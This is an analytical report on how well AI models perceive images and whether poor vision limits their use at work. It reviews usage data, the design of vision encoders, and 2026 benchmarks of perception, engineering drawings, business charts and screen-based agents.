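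Comparing exposure with actual use gives more direct evidence against the visual explanation. One widely used exposure measure suggests that language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics occupations, but Anthropic found that Claude's use covered only 33% of them. People may do some of the remaining tasks with other companies' models. Still, these occupations rely heavily on text and code, so the size of the gap suggests that a lot of suitable text work is also done without AI.

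Anthropic also surveyed Claude users in 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to records of their Claude use. Asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about particular situations. Some also mentioned building trust and managing others. Poor vision wasn't among the common answers. However, about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, and few came from construction or transport. Respondents may also think that AI reads drawings badly today but not that it always will.

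### Why people might attach few images

Suppose only 2% of the messages a company's employees send to a chatbot include an image. The employees might have little work that involves images. They might have tried sending drawings, received bad answers and gone back to doing the job themselves. Or sending an image might be difficult or impossible, because the company's software passes only text to the model, a security rule blocks uploads, or the photographs are on a phone while the chatbot is on a desktop computer.

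Low use of AI for visual work would support the visual explanation only if bad answers caused it. If the cause were little demand, better vision would hardly change how much a company used AI. If the cause were the software, the company would need a better connection between it and the AI, not necessarily a better model. Usage records alone can't separate these causes because they omit tasks that nobody brought to the AI.

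The three cases should look different over time, however:

| Reason for few images | Do people who try an image try again? | After a model that reads images better | After uploading becomes easier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little visual work | Only when another such task comes up | Little change | Little change |
| Poor results | Less often than after a text request | More images | Little lasting change |
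| Awkward software | Often, if they have a way to do it | Little change | More images |

To use these differences, researchers would need records of whether each work message included an image, whether the task required it, which model answered and what the person did next. A user who corrects the answer twice and then never uploads a drawing again probably got a bad result. New models usually get better at text and images together, so researchers would have to check whether image requests grew faster than text requests from the same people after a release.

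The effect of AI's reputation on usage is harder to measure. An architect who has heard that chatbots misread floor plans may never upload one, and usage records can't distinguish that architect from someone who has no floor plans. Only a study of the work itself could do that. For example, researchers could ask a random sample of workers to list their tasks for a week, say which ones depended on an image, and explain why they did or didn't try AI. This would also give the share of working time that depends on images, which neither task ratings nor chat records provide.

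An experiment would show most clearly whether models' poor vision or the difficulty of uploading photographs limits the use of AI more. A company with many similar offices could give some, chosen at random, a model that reads images better, and give the others an easier way to upload photographs to the old model. If AI use rose much more in the offices with the better model, poor vision would be the larger obstacle at that company.

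Researchers outside the AI companies can't do much of this with existing data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that a few AI companies hold most of the data on real use, while public datasets overrepresent casual conversations. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups designed studies of Claude use, and Anthropic collected the data. A study of images at work could use the same arrangement. As a much simpler first step, OpenAI or Anthropic could publish the share of work messages that include an image, by occupation.

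## Controlled tests of visual perception

In a controlled test, the testers know what each image shows, so they can check the model's answer. Records of chatbot use can't show whether a model misread an image, because nobody has checked what the image contained. In controlled tests, leading models still misread pictures that almost any adult reads correctly. Part of the reason is how images are fed into a language model.

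### How an image enters a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Before it can use an image, other software has to turn the image into vectors of the same kind. In the most common design, this happens in four steps:

1. Software resizes the image to fit the model's limits and cuts it into a grid of small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels across.
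2. A neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patch's surroundings.
3. A smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for text.
4. The language model takes in the image's vectors together with the words of the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

AI companies publish few details of how their leading models do this, so some may work differently.

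Resizing can remove detail before the model processes the image. A floor plan scanned from A3 paper at 300 dots per inch is about 4,960 pixels wide, and a digit 2 mm high is about 24 pixels high. If the software shrinks the plan to 1,500 pixels wide, the digit is only 7 pixels high, and a 6 differs from an 8 by a pixel or two. One patch may then hold most of the dimension "3.60" and part of the wall beside it.

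Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, measured how much enlarging part of an image helps a model. They trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to crop an image and inspect the crop at up to four times its original width and height. They left the vision encoder unchanged. They then tested the model on *PerceptionBench* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of 3,000 questions about basic visual skills. The original model answered 46.6% correctly and the trained model 59.7%. With the same crops but no enlargement, the trained model answered 52.2% correctly.

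Enlarging a picture adds no information, so the 7.5-point difference seems to come from details that were already in the image. However, the model had trained on enlarged cut-outs, so some of the difference may have arisen because it performed poorly on small ones.

Detail also disappears in the encoder. Many encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn by matching images to captions. A caption might mention a kitchen with a window but rarely which way the door opens, so this training does little to preserve such details. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark built from "CLIP-blind" pairs, images that differ in important visual details but have very similar CLIP vectors. If two floor plans have nearly the same vectors, a language model can hardly tell them apart, however well it reasons.

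The language model can also miss details that the encoder has kept. *Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* examined models that failed to read characters in images. It found that the encoder favoured whole objects over the fine texture that formed the characters, and that the language model often attended to the wrong regions.

In the common design, the encoder also processes the image without the question, so it produces the same vectors whether the question is about the width of the bathroom or the colour of the paper. A person asked for the width would look closely at the bathroom. A tool for cropping and enlarging parts of the image lets the model do something similar, because it can choose where to look after reading the question.

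Finally, the model does most of its reasoning in words, and some visual facts are hard to put into words. A plumber can use a finger to follow one pipe through a tangle of others, but would struggle to describe its path precisely enough for someone else to draw it.

### Scores on basic visual skills

The paper *Vision language models are blind* made the problem widely known in 2024. Its test, BlindTest, consisted of very simple tasks, such as counting the points where two lines cross or judging whether two circles overlap. Four leading models of the time averaged under 60%. Those models are long out of date, but similar newer tests still show large gaps.

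*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) took its tasks from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development. The 388 questions need little reading or background knowledge. Adults answered 94.1% correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, answered 49.7% correctly. In a pilot comparison, it scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. Later models have scored higher.

Following lines was one of Gemini's weakest skills. It scored 13.2% at tracing which ends of tangled lines belong together, while adults scored 89.5%. The benchmark has only about 18 questions for each type of task, so scores for single types are rough. Chen and colleagues also had image and video generators answer 280 questions by drawing the solution, for example by marking a path through a maze. The generators were unreliable overall, but their results were promising for line-following and for spotting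 small differences. These promising results fit the idea that having to reason in words is part of the difficulty.

PerceptionBench covers more recent models. Yao and colleagues reproduce scores for 16 of them from its official leaderboard as of 21 September 2026, and none reached 60%. The table below shows scores for four of the top models, and its last column gives the best score among all 16 on each skill.

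| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating things | 76.7% | 70.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 76.7% |
| Relations between objects | 69.7% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 58.8% | 69.7% |
| Comparing | 67.0% | 59.1% | 56.1% | 61.7% | 67.0% |
| Reading text | 54.9% | 61.2% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Counting | 62.4% | 59.7% | 52.9% | 56.9% | 62.4% |
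| Attributes of objects | 62.1% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| Integrating context | 60.0% | 53.3% | 59.8% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Fine-grained recognition | 55.9% | 55.9% | 51.6% | 54.8% | 56.6% |
| Depth and 3D | 55.5% | 52.4% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 55.5% |
| Avoiding hallucination | 26.9% | 41.7% | 45.0% | 40.6% | 50.6% |
| Overall | 59.7% | 58.5% | 57.2% | 56.2% | 59.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first overall but ties for last among the 16 models at avoiding hallucination, meaning answers that the image doesn't support. It also reads text worse than several lower-ranked models. The overall ranking is therefore of little use to a firm choosing a model to read meter photographs.

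The table has no human scores, so some of the missing 40 points may come from questions that people would also get wrong. Yao and colleagues' small open model, with its enlarging tool, scored as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. The test conditions differed, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a good part of the shortfall comes from how models look at images, which developers can change without building a new model.

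*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addressed the lack of a human comparison by testing people first. It kept a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly, the image alone supported the answer, and nobody could work out the answer from the text. The benchmark was published in November with 2,876 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, at 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 63.9%.

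GPT-6 Astra did well at recognising shapes (89.9%), tracing lines (84.0%) and reading charts (78.7%). It was much worse at reading exact text (45.3%) and at counting (27.5%), although no other model counted better. One question was how many rings in a picture were exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer was 106, but in an earlier run the model answered 56, 78 and 121 in three attempts.

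Another picture contained a speech bubble with the misspelt word "cirto". Su and colleagues print answers from four models, and all four replied "grito", Spanish for "shout", every time. They gave the word that would normally appear there. An office that photographs serial numbers or handwritten names needs the exact characters, and such an error is hard to notice because the wrong answer looks more sensible than the right one.

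These scores are also generous because a question counts as solved if any of three attempts is right. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% under this rule, but its average accuracy on a single attempt could be as low as 22% if it got each solved question right only once. Single-attempt accuracy matters in practice because a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which attempt is correct.

Neither HumanSightBench nor the September PerceptionBench table includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Of the models just before them, GPT-6 Astra averages 83.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 averages 74.7% on five vision tasks run by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software.

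### Separating perception from reasoning

A model can answer a question about an image wrongly because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly about it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, designed an experiment to separate these causes. They used puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People solve these puzzles easily, but models long did poorly on them, which many researchers took as a sign of weak reasoning.

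Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were misreading the grids, so they divided the task into two stages. In the first stage, a model describes the objects in each image, with their colours and shapes. It sees only one image at a time, so it can't start working out the rule. In the second stage, a model receives all the images with their descriptions and solves the puzzle. The rule is as hard to find as before, but the model no longer depends entirely on how it reads the images while solving the puzzle.

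They first used the same model for both stages:

| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ARC: small coloured grids | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO: which drawings share a concept | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE: which objects switch on a light | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

LLaVA-1.5, a weak open model, solved 82.5% of the ACRE puzzles when GPT-4o described the pictures for it, up from 22.0% without those descriptions. GPT-4o solved 93.0% unaided, so its descriptions closed 85% of the 71-point gap between the two models. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently reason well enough to solve most of these puzzles once it had a correct description of the pictures.

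The 85% may be somewhat too high as a measure of perception alone. The first-stage instructions specified which kinds of features the model should describe, and deciding what matters in a picture arguably involves a little reasoning. The two-stage version also lets the model work in more steps.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 puzzles from each set and assigned every failure to the earliest step that went wrong. When the models had only the images, 103 of 120 failures began with a perception error. With descriptions, perception errors fell to 62, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34. This is probably because the models now got past the perception step on some puzzles and then failed at the reasoning step, not because they had become worse at reasoning.

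Removing 41 perception errors produced only 24 more correct answers. Any analysis that blames most failures on vision may therefore overstate how many failures better vision would prevent. If an office finds that 80% of its failed damage claims began with a misread photograph, perfect vision wouldn't fix all of that 80%, because some claims would still go wrong at a later step.

GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are now old, and ARC puzzles are no longer a weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series. That score alone doesn't show that the model sees better, because testers can also present such grids as lists of numbers. The experiment is still the clearest demonstration that poor perception can be mistaken for poor reasoning.

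Scale, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, examined errors on tasks closer to professional work. Its benchmark, VisualToolBench, has 1,204 tasks from medicine, finance, science, sport and everyday life. In one, the model must solve a structural engineering problem from a messy hand-drawn diagram. Important details in the images are often hidden, rotated or badly framed. The models had tools to crop and enhance the images.

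No model passed more than 19% of the tasks, and most passed under 10%. Perception errors made up 71% to 82% of the mistakes in three representative models' answers. Having tools didn't guarantee better answers. OpenAI's o3 used them 16,116 times and did worse than GPT-5, which used them 10,212 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better without tools. Yao and colleagues' later results suggest that models need specific training before such tools help much.

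However, Scale kept a task only if at least two of three leading models had failed it, and the images were deliberately made hard to read. Perception errors were therefore likely to be the most common kind. The 71% to 82% figures don't show what share of AI's mistakes in an ordinary office come from misread images.

A model can also misread an image and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu found that 29% of a leading model's correct answers to visual reasoning questions contained a misreading of the image. Those errors didn't affect the answers, but they might affect the result of a longer job in which somebody uses the same reading again for another purpose.

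### How far the tests resemble work

These tests include tasks that nobody does for a living, such as counting coloured rings, and several contain only questions that models tend to fail. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well, and say their scores therefore don't estimate everyday error rates. They say PerceptionBench also started from an analysis of where models fail.

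How far a model trails people on visual tests depends heavily on the questions. *BLINK*, a benchmark from 2024, turned 14 classic computer-vision tasks into multiple-choice questions, such as which of two points in a photograph is nearer to the camera. People score 95.7% on it. Gemini 3 Pro scores 87.4%, about 8 points lower, according to Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*, an online table of results. On BabyVision, another test of basic vision, the same model scored 49.7%, about 44 points below the adult score of 94.1%. Guessing explains some of the difference, because it helps less on BabyVision, where about two-thirds of the questions have no options to choose from. But the two tests also measure different skills, so a firm would need to know which one its own images resemble.

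The way questions are selected may even reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Kimi K2.6, an older Chinese model, by 17 points on PerceptionBench but loses to it by 5 on HumanSightBench. Su and colleagues may have used GPT-5.6 Sol, or models like it, to screen their questions, which would leave questions it is especially likely to fail. Differences in image size or settings could also explain the reversal.

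Even so, selection can't fully explain the gap between models and people. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) tested models on pictures of simple shapes in various colours and sizes. Every model did worse as the problems grew larger, and all performed clearly worse than people. Many work documents are large in this sense. An electrical plan may have hundreds of nearly identical symbols, while a photograph of a leaking pipe has one main subject.

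*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best answer to the objection because it uses more ordinary images. It includes 1,038 images crowded with detail, such as forms, charts, tables, software screens and street scenes. Models had to describe each image, and another model checked the descriptions against about ten specific facts per image. A description scored zero if it got any of the facts marked essential wrong.

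ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored highest of the 25 models, at 70.1%. It reached 79.2% on natural scenes, but almost all models did worst on software screens. These results show that perception errors also occur in the kinds of material offices handle.

For many purposes, the scoring overstates the problem. Images have about four essential facts on average, so a model that gets each fact right 93% of the time would get all of them right on only about 75% of images, if its errors were independent. An accuracy of 93% on each fact may be enough for a manager who wants the gist of a chart, but a clerk who copies figures from a table into a payment system needs every digit to be right, so the stricter score is the relevant one.

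Wei and colleagues' methods could bias the scores in either direction. They picked unusually dense images and based many of the less essential facts on errors that models had already made, which lowers scores. But they had leading models write the reference descriptions and threw out images on which those models couldn't agree, which probably removed some of the hardest images.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hong Kong ran a broader test and reached a more favourable conclusion. In an annual report on image understanding in multimodal models, they compared 28 models on recognition, reasoning, aesthetic judgement and safety. They found that basic visual ability was mature overall, and that the models differed more in higher-level reasoning and aesthetic judgement.

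This is compatible with the poor scores elsewhere if models are now good at saying what a picture shows but unreliable about exact details, such as how many items there are, which line leads where or which letters someone wrote. A model may then be good enough to sort tenants' photographs into leaks, mould and broken windows for a property manager, but not to take measurements from a plan. Poor vision is therefore a plausible obstacle mainly to work that depends on exact details.

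### How fast visual scores are rising

BLINK has the longest record of repeated results. The best model in the original paper, GPT-4V, scored 51% in 2024. Wizwand lists 66.5% for GPT-5 and 73.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and 87.4% for Gemini 3 Pro in January 2026. The gap to human performance shrank from 22 points to 8 between the two Gemini models. Some of that improvement may come from training on similar questions, since BLINK had been public for well over a year.

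On PerceptionBench, scores differ widely between some models from the same company. Kimi K3 scores 58.5%, up from 42.6% for Kimi K2.6, and Claude Fable 5 scores 57.2%, up from 47.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Claude difference is partly due to Fable 5 being a more powerful class of model, rather than to progress over time. GPT-5.6 Sol scores only 4 points more than GPT-5.5. On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra scores 28 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this would overstate the gain if Su and colleagues screened their questions with GPT-5.6 Sol.

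*Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports an informal comparison that didn't depend on a published question set. The newsletter tested leading models on image problems in August 2025 and again in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many problems that the best models of the year before could not, but Google's Gemini models still couldn't solve them. The two leading models were still about as good as young children at geometric reasoning.

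Models' visual ability is therefore improving quickly, and firms may be judging it by older models. A builder who gave up on AI in early 2025 because it misread drawings was using a model far worse than today's.

However, models won't improve at all visual tasks at the same speed. The eight models tested on HumanSightBench scored from 24.0% to 65.6% overall, but only from 4.6% to 27.5% on counting. A warehouse that wants to count boxes from a photograph may gain little from a new model that is much better at reading charts.

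## Tests on professional documents, drawings and software screens

Professional work usually involves more than answering one question about one picture. A surveyor, for example, might compare a floor plan with site photographs and a price list, then write a report. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this kind of work. In these tests, the newest models read some engineering drawings very well, and many of their failures have causes other than misreading images.

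### MKA: office tasks that depend on images

*MKA* (Multimodal Knowledge Agent), by Singh, Yogin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tested AI agents on 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten sectors such as construction, healthcare, finance and law. Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks. Each task comes with 2 to 45 files, such as floor plans, circuit diagrams, X-rays, scanned forms and spreadsheets. In 88% of the tasks, the agent has to produce a file, usually a report, slide deck or spreadsheet.

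In one task, the agent receives a road inspection report with photographs, a manual for classifying road damage and a contractor's price list. It has to find damage that appears in the photographs but not in the inspector's written log, then estimate the cost of repairs.

The tasks have an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria each, which experts weighted from 1 to 5 by importance. A task's score is the weight of the criteria passed divided by the total weight. Another AI agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files and marks them. Experts also marked work from 50 of the tasks. The marking agent agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criteria, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%.

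Many criteria, such as basic formatting, are easy, so Singh and colleagues report a separate score for harder criteria, those that at least one of four slightly older models didn't pass reliably.

| Model | Harder criteria | All criteria | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% | 73.3% | 83.2 | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% | 71.9% | 29.2 | $5.63 |
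| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% | 71.0% | 33.8 | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% | 69.3% | 18.5 | $6.03 |

The differences among the top three models on the harder criteria are within the margin of error. Google made both the benchmark and one of the models, Gemini, but OpenAI's model did the marking, which gives some protection against bias.

With 71 criteria per task, a score of 73% means that a typical report fails about 19 of them, some trivial and some serious. It isn't the share of reports that were fit to use. Singh and colleagues don't publish the share of tasks with no failures, because a single marking error could change the result for a whole task. They also give no score for people, so it's unclear how many of those 19 criteria a professional working under the same conditions would fail.

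### Turning files into text

Singh and colleagues found that agents given a folder of documents tend to convert everything into plain text or tables instead of looking at the files. The agents use text-recognition software on scans and write scripts to analyse drawings, even though the models can view images directly and would often understand the files better that way.

Singh and colleagues attribute the habit to training centred on code, which is plausible. In a programming task, nearly everything worth reading is text. An agent that searches the files, extracts what it needs and runs a script will usually succeed, so training reinforces that way of working. The agent may then treat an architect's folder like a folder of code. But Singh and colleagues didn't compare models trained on more and less code, so this is still a hypothesis.

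The tools probably encourage the habit too. In MKA, the agent receives file locations rather than the pictures themselves. To look at a PDF page, it has to run a command that turns the page into an image and then open the image, but it can extract the whole document's text with one command. *AEC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of construction documents, describes a similar pattern in general-purpose coding agents, which search and parse documents with command-line tools and often add page images for visual checks.

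An agent that reads 3.60 on a plan as 3.80 needs better perception, while one that never opened the plan might only need an instruction to look at it, or software that shows it every page by default. Either failure can put the same wrong floor area in a report, and the firm would have to check the agent's log to find out which had happened.

### Removing the image viewer

Singh and colleagues reran the tasks without Gemini 4 Carbon's image-viewing tool to measure how much the images mattered. The agent could still extract text, run scripts and search the web.

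Singh and colleagues ran the same experiment on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Gemini scored 88.1% with the tool and 88.2% without it. GDPval's files include PDFs and slide decks, but a script can extract most of the information that matters. A model can therefore do well on GDPval without visual input, so GDPval scores are weak evidence about visual work. Singh and colleagues make a similar criticism of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, but they did not run the experiment on it.

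On MKA, removing the tool lowered Gemini's score by 5.9 percentage points on the harder criteria and 4.6 points overall. Without the tool, the agent took 28% more turns and produced 40% more output.

A loss of six points is surprisingly small for a benchmark of visual work. The agent had found ways to work without seeing the images. For example, it printed them as patterns of text characters and wrote programs to measure the distance between lines. This worked fairly well on a drawing of a machine part, where it scored 63% on the harder criteria, compared with 76% when it could see the drawing, though it processed 4.6 times as much input. On the road inspection, its score fell from 87% to 14%. A pothole appeared in its printout as a dark cluster of characters, but the agent didn't recognise it.

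The experiment shows how much Gemini's vision helps it, but not how much it loses by misreading images. Even with the image viewer, it missed 46% of the harder criteria by weight. Some of those failures probably came from misread images, and others from bad calculations or forgotten instructions. Testers could separate these causes by giving the agent accurate written descriptions of every image, much as Wang and colleagues did with puzzles. Other models may depend on the viewer more or less than Gemini does.

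### Business decisions with and without charts

*Seeing Is Not Deciding* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared decisions that models made with and without images. Nine models each acted as a company's chief executive in 50 invented situations. Each model did five tasks per situation, first with only a written report and then with the same report plus charts of the company's finances, growth and operations. An automatic scorer gave each answer a score between 0 and 1.

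| Task | Report only | Report and charts | Average change | Models that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the main problem | 0.664 | 0.733 | +0.07 | 7 of 9 |
| Rank the evidence | 0.703 | 0.801 | +0.10 | 9 of 9 |
| Reallocate the budget | 0.661 | 0.585 | −0.08 | 0 of 9 |
| Forecast risks | 0.457 | 0.695 | +0.24 | 9 of 9 |
| Justify decisions to the board | 0.562 | 0.732 | +0.17 | 9 of 9 |

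The gains overstate the value of seeing a chart. The charts contained figures missing from the report, so they gave the models extra information. Some of the scoring also rewarded models for citing evidence in the charts, which a model that hadn't seen them could hardly do. The effect varied a lot between models, with Claude Opus 4.8 improving by only 0.01 at forecasting.

Dai and colleagues therefore tried a third version, in which they typed out the charts' key figures as text. In forecasting, the typed figures accounted for about 0.10 of the gain, and showing them as charts added another 0.14. So the models forecast better from charts than from the same key figures in text, which suggests that images are not always a handicap.

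The budget task required models to move money between business units without breaking numerical limits. Adding typed figures lowered the average score by 0.046, and the charts lowered it by a further 0.031. About 60% of the total drop therefore came from having more numbers to handle rather than from the charts. With the charts, models made more use of the visual evidence but also broke the limits more often.

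When Dai and colleagues showed only one of the three types of chart, each model's best type raised its budget score, by 0.052 on average. This figure somewhat overstates the gain because they picked the best type after seeing the results. Still, a firm whose AI makes bad budgets from a crowded dashboard might gain more by removing charts than by buying a model with better vision.

The pattern was similar when people compared GPT-5.4 mini's answers without knowing which were based on charts. They preferred the chart-based answer in 79% of the forecasting cases but only 41% of the budget cases. No other model's answers were checked this way. Most of the nine models were small or are now well behind the leaders, so the size of these effects may have changed.

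### Documents and charts

Models can get ordinary business documents wrong even when every word is legible. *GDP.pdf* (2026) is a benchmark of practitioners' questions about original PDFs, such as how many fixtures a floor plan shows or where a lease sets out who pays for a loss. It found that standard visual-reasoning scores are a poor guide to performance on this work. An answer might depend on a footnote three pages away from the flowchart it qualifies, so the model has to find the relevant parts of the document as well as read them accurately.

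People don't always score 100% on such tests. In *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines* (2026), four geography students answered questions about maps that use shading to show statistics. They averaged 92.9% overall and 83.7% on one of the five types of question. A model that scored 85% overall on this test would be about 8 points below the students and 15 points below a perfect score.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.7% on the chart questions in HumanSightBench. People had answered every question in the benchmark correctly, so this is a real shortfall, although the benchmark leaves out questions that models find easy.

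### Engineering and building drawings

A model can know a lot about construction and still read construction drawings poorly. According to *DrawingVQA* (2026), GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 90% of the questions on construction certification exams in earlier studies, but it scored only 48.9% on questions about real drawings. Newer models do much better.

*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on drawings from real bridges, tunnels and other infrastructure. The questions required models to connect a number or label to the right object and choose every correct answer from six options. A random guess would succeed once in 56 attempts. The models also had to redraw printed pages as editable files and adapt existing designs.

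| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer questions about one sheet | 72.2% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| Redraw a page, overall score | 59.8 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| Put lines and labels in the right place and on the right layer | 40.8 | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| Write the changed values in a new design correctly | 40.3% | 49.1% | 47.9% |

The layers are groups within the file, such as reinforcement bars or dimensions, which let an engineer edit everything of one kind at once. A printed page doesn't show them, so the model has to work out the purpose of each line. GPT-6 Astra often drew a line in exactly the right place but put it on the wrong layer. The page would print correctly, and an engineer might notice the problem only when trying to edit the drawing.

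In the design task, a model might have to widen a concrete slab in a drawing from 325 to 350 cm and update every number that depends on the width. GPT-6 Astra usually removed the outdated values but got fewer than half of the new ones right. In one case, it treated a skewed structure as rectangular, calculated a bar length of 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm, and got the totals wrong as a result. On average, leaving the drawings unchanged would have earned a higher page score than the model's edits.

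GPT-6 Astra can read and redraw these drawings but can't reliably follow the engineering rules that connect one value to another, so visual perception is clearly not its main obstacle here. However, the test used clean prints made directly from the designers' files. Zheng and colleagues leave scans and marked-up prints, which are common on building sites, to future work.

*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much lower scores on large mechanical, architectural and transport drawings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 11 models, at 52.7%, but the tests didn't include any GPT-6 models. Models had to write their own answers, and an answer scored zero if any essential part was missing or wrong.

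Better access to detail helped a lot. When Li and colleagues added four enlarged sections to the full drawing, the average score of four models rose from 36.4% to 49.3%. They also sorted a sample of mistakes by where the model first went wrong:

| Type of mistake | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Misread a number, symbol or other local detail | 12.1% |
| Connected a detail to the wrong object | 17.2% |
| Misunderstood how objects or views relate to each other | 47.3% |
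| Had most of the right evidence but reached the wrong answer | 23.4% |

If assigning a dimension to the wrong wall counts as a perception error, 77% of these mistakes were perceptual. That figure is an upper limit, because tracing a connection between two views of a building also takes some reasoning. Only about one mistake in eight came from misreading a local detail.

Li and colleagues give no human score. The closest comparison with professionals comes from Handoff, a company whose product prepares takeoffs (lists of the materials a building job needs, based on its drawings). On Handoff's own benchmark, professional estimators scored 77.6%, seven general models scored between 35% and 61%, and the company's specialised system scored 81.6%. Handoff has an obvious interest in publishing a test that its product wins, so these figures need confirmation. If they're right, general models are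 still well behind estimators, but adding tools and construction knowledge may be enough to close the gap.

*ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) tested how well models and people could match photographs, floor plans and other drawings of the same building. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.9%, while people averaged 35.4%, and guessing would give about 25%. The result shows that a test can be hard for most people and fairly easy for AI, but it doesn't show that models beat professionals, because the people tested weren't architects.

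A firm that uses a cheaper model may get worse results. *Blueprint2CAD* (2026) tested six models, most of them smaller ones, on whether an engineering drawing matched a picture of a machine part. None reached 70% accuracy on this yes-or-no question. Reasoning step by step in words didn't fix their difficulty with changes of viewpoint.

### Time horizons for work on a screen

An agent that can operate software by looking at the screen could do office work in programs that have no direct connection to AI. Agents were still very limited at this in July 2025, when METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software, mathematics and science questions, where they were roughly 50 to 200 minutes.

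METR used published results from nine benchmarks rather than running new trials. Its main source for screen work was OSWorld, which has 369 tasks in programs such as the Chrome browser and the image editor GIMP. An AI agent does each task on a real Linux desktop, and a script checks the result.

For OSWorld, METR had only each agent's overall score, not its results on individual tasks. It therefore assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, and calculated the time horizon that would produce each agent's actual score. It estimated human times by dividing the demonstration lengths in the OSWorld paper by the human success rate of 72.36%, to allow for tasks that people often fail.

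A simplified calculation shows how this works. Epoch AI gives a median human time of about 112 seconds, which becomes 155 seconds after METR's adjustment. The top system in spring 2025 scored 42.5%. If every task took 155 seconds, the time-horizon formula with METR's assumed slope, b ≈ 0.87, would give

0.425 = 1 / (1 + (155/h)^0.87)

so h would be about 109 seconds, or just under two minutes.

METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy, and that its OSWorld estimate is especially uncertain. At a score of 42.5%, halving or doubling the assumed slope b in the simplified calculation moves the horizon only to about 77 or 130 seconds. But at a score of 85%, METR's slope gives a horizon of about 19 minutes, half that slope gives more than two hours, and double gives seven minutes. Now that agents score this highly, we can't learn much about their time horizon from OSWorld.

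Poor vision doesn't fully explain the short horizons of 2025, either. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, METR also found very short horizons for agents that received the page's underlying structure instead of a picture. OSWorld's creators had found inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures they examined, so METR suggested that poor tools might be part of the problem. Horizons for computer use were already growing about as fast as those for software, but were roughly two years behind.

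### OSWorld after agents passed the human score

Agents have since overtaken people on OSWorld. In the original study, people scored about 72% and the best model scored 12%. *Agent Alpha* (2026) reported 77.3% in February for a system built on GPT-5.2. By July, leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). Epoch AI had expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025, so even this rapid progress was somewhat slower than its forecast.

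Not all of this progress comes from better use of the screen. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists recent results obtained under different rules, with some agents allowed to type commands directly to the computer as well as click. An agent can rename a hundred files with one command, without looking at any of them. This helps a firm if its software accepts commands, but not if it relies on an old program that can only be operated through windows and buttons.

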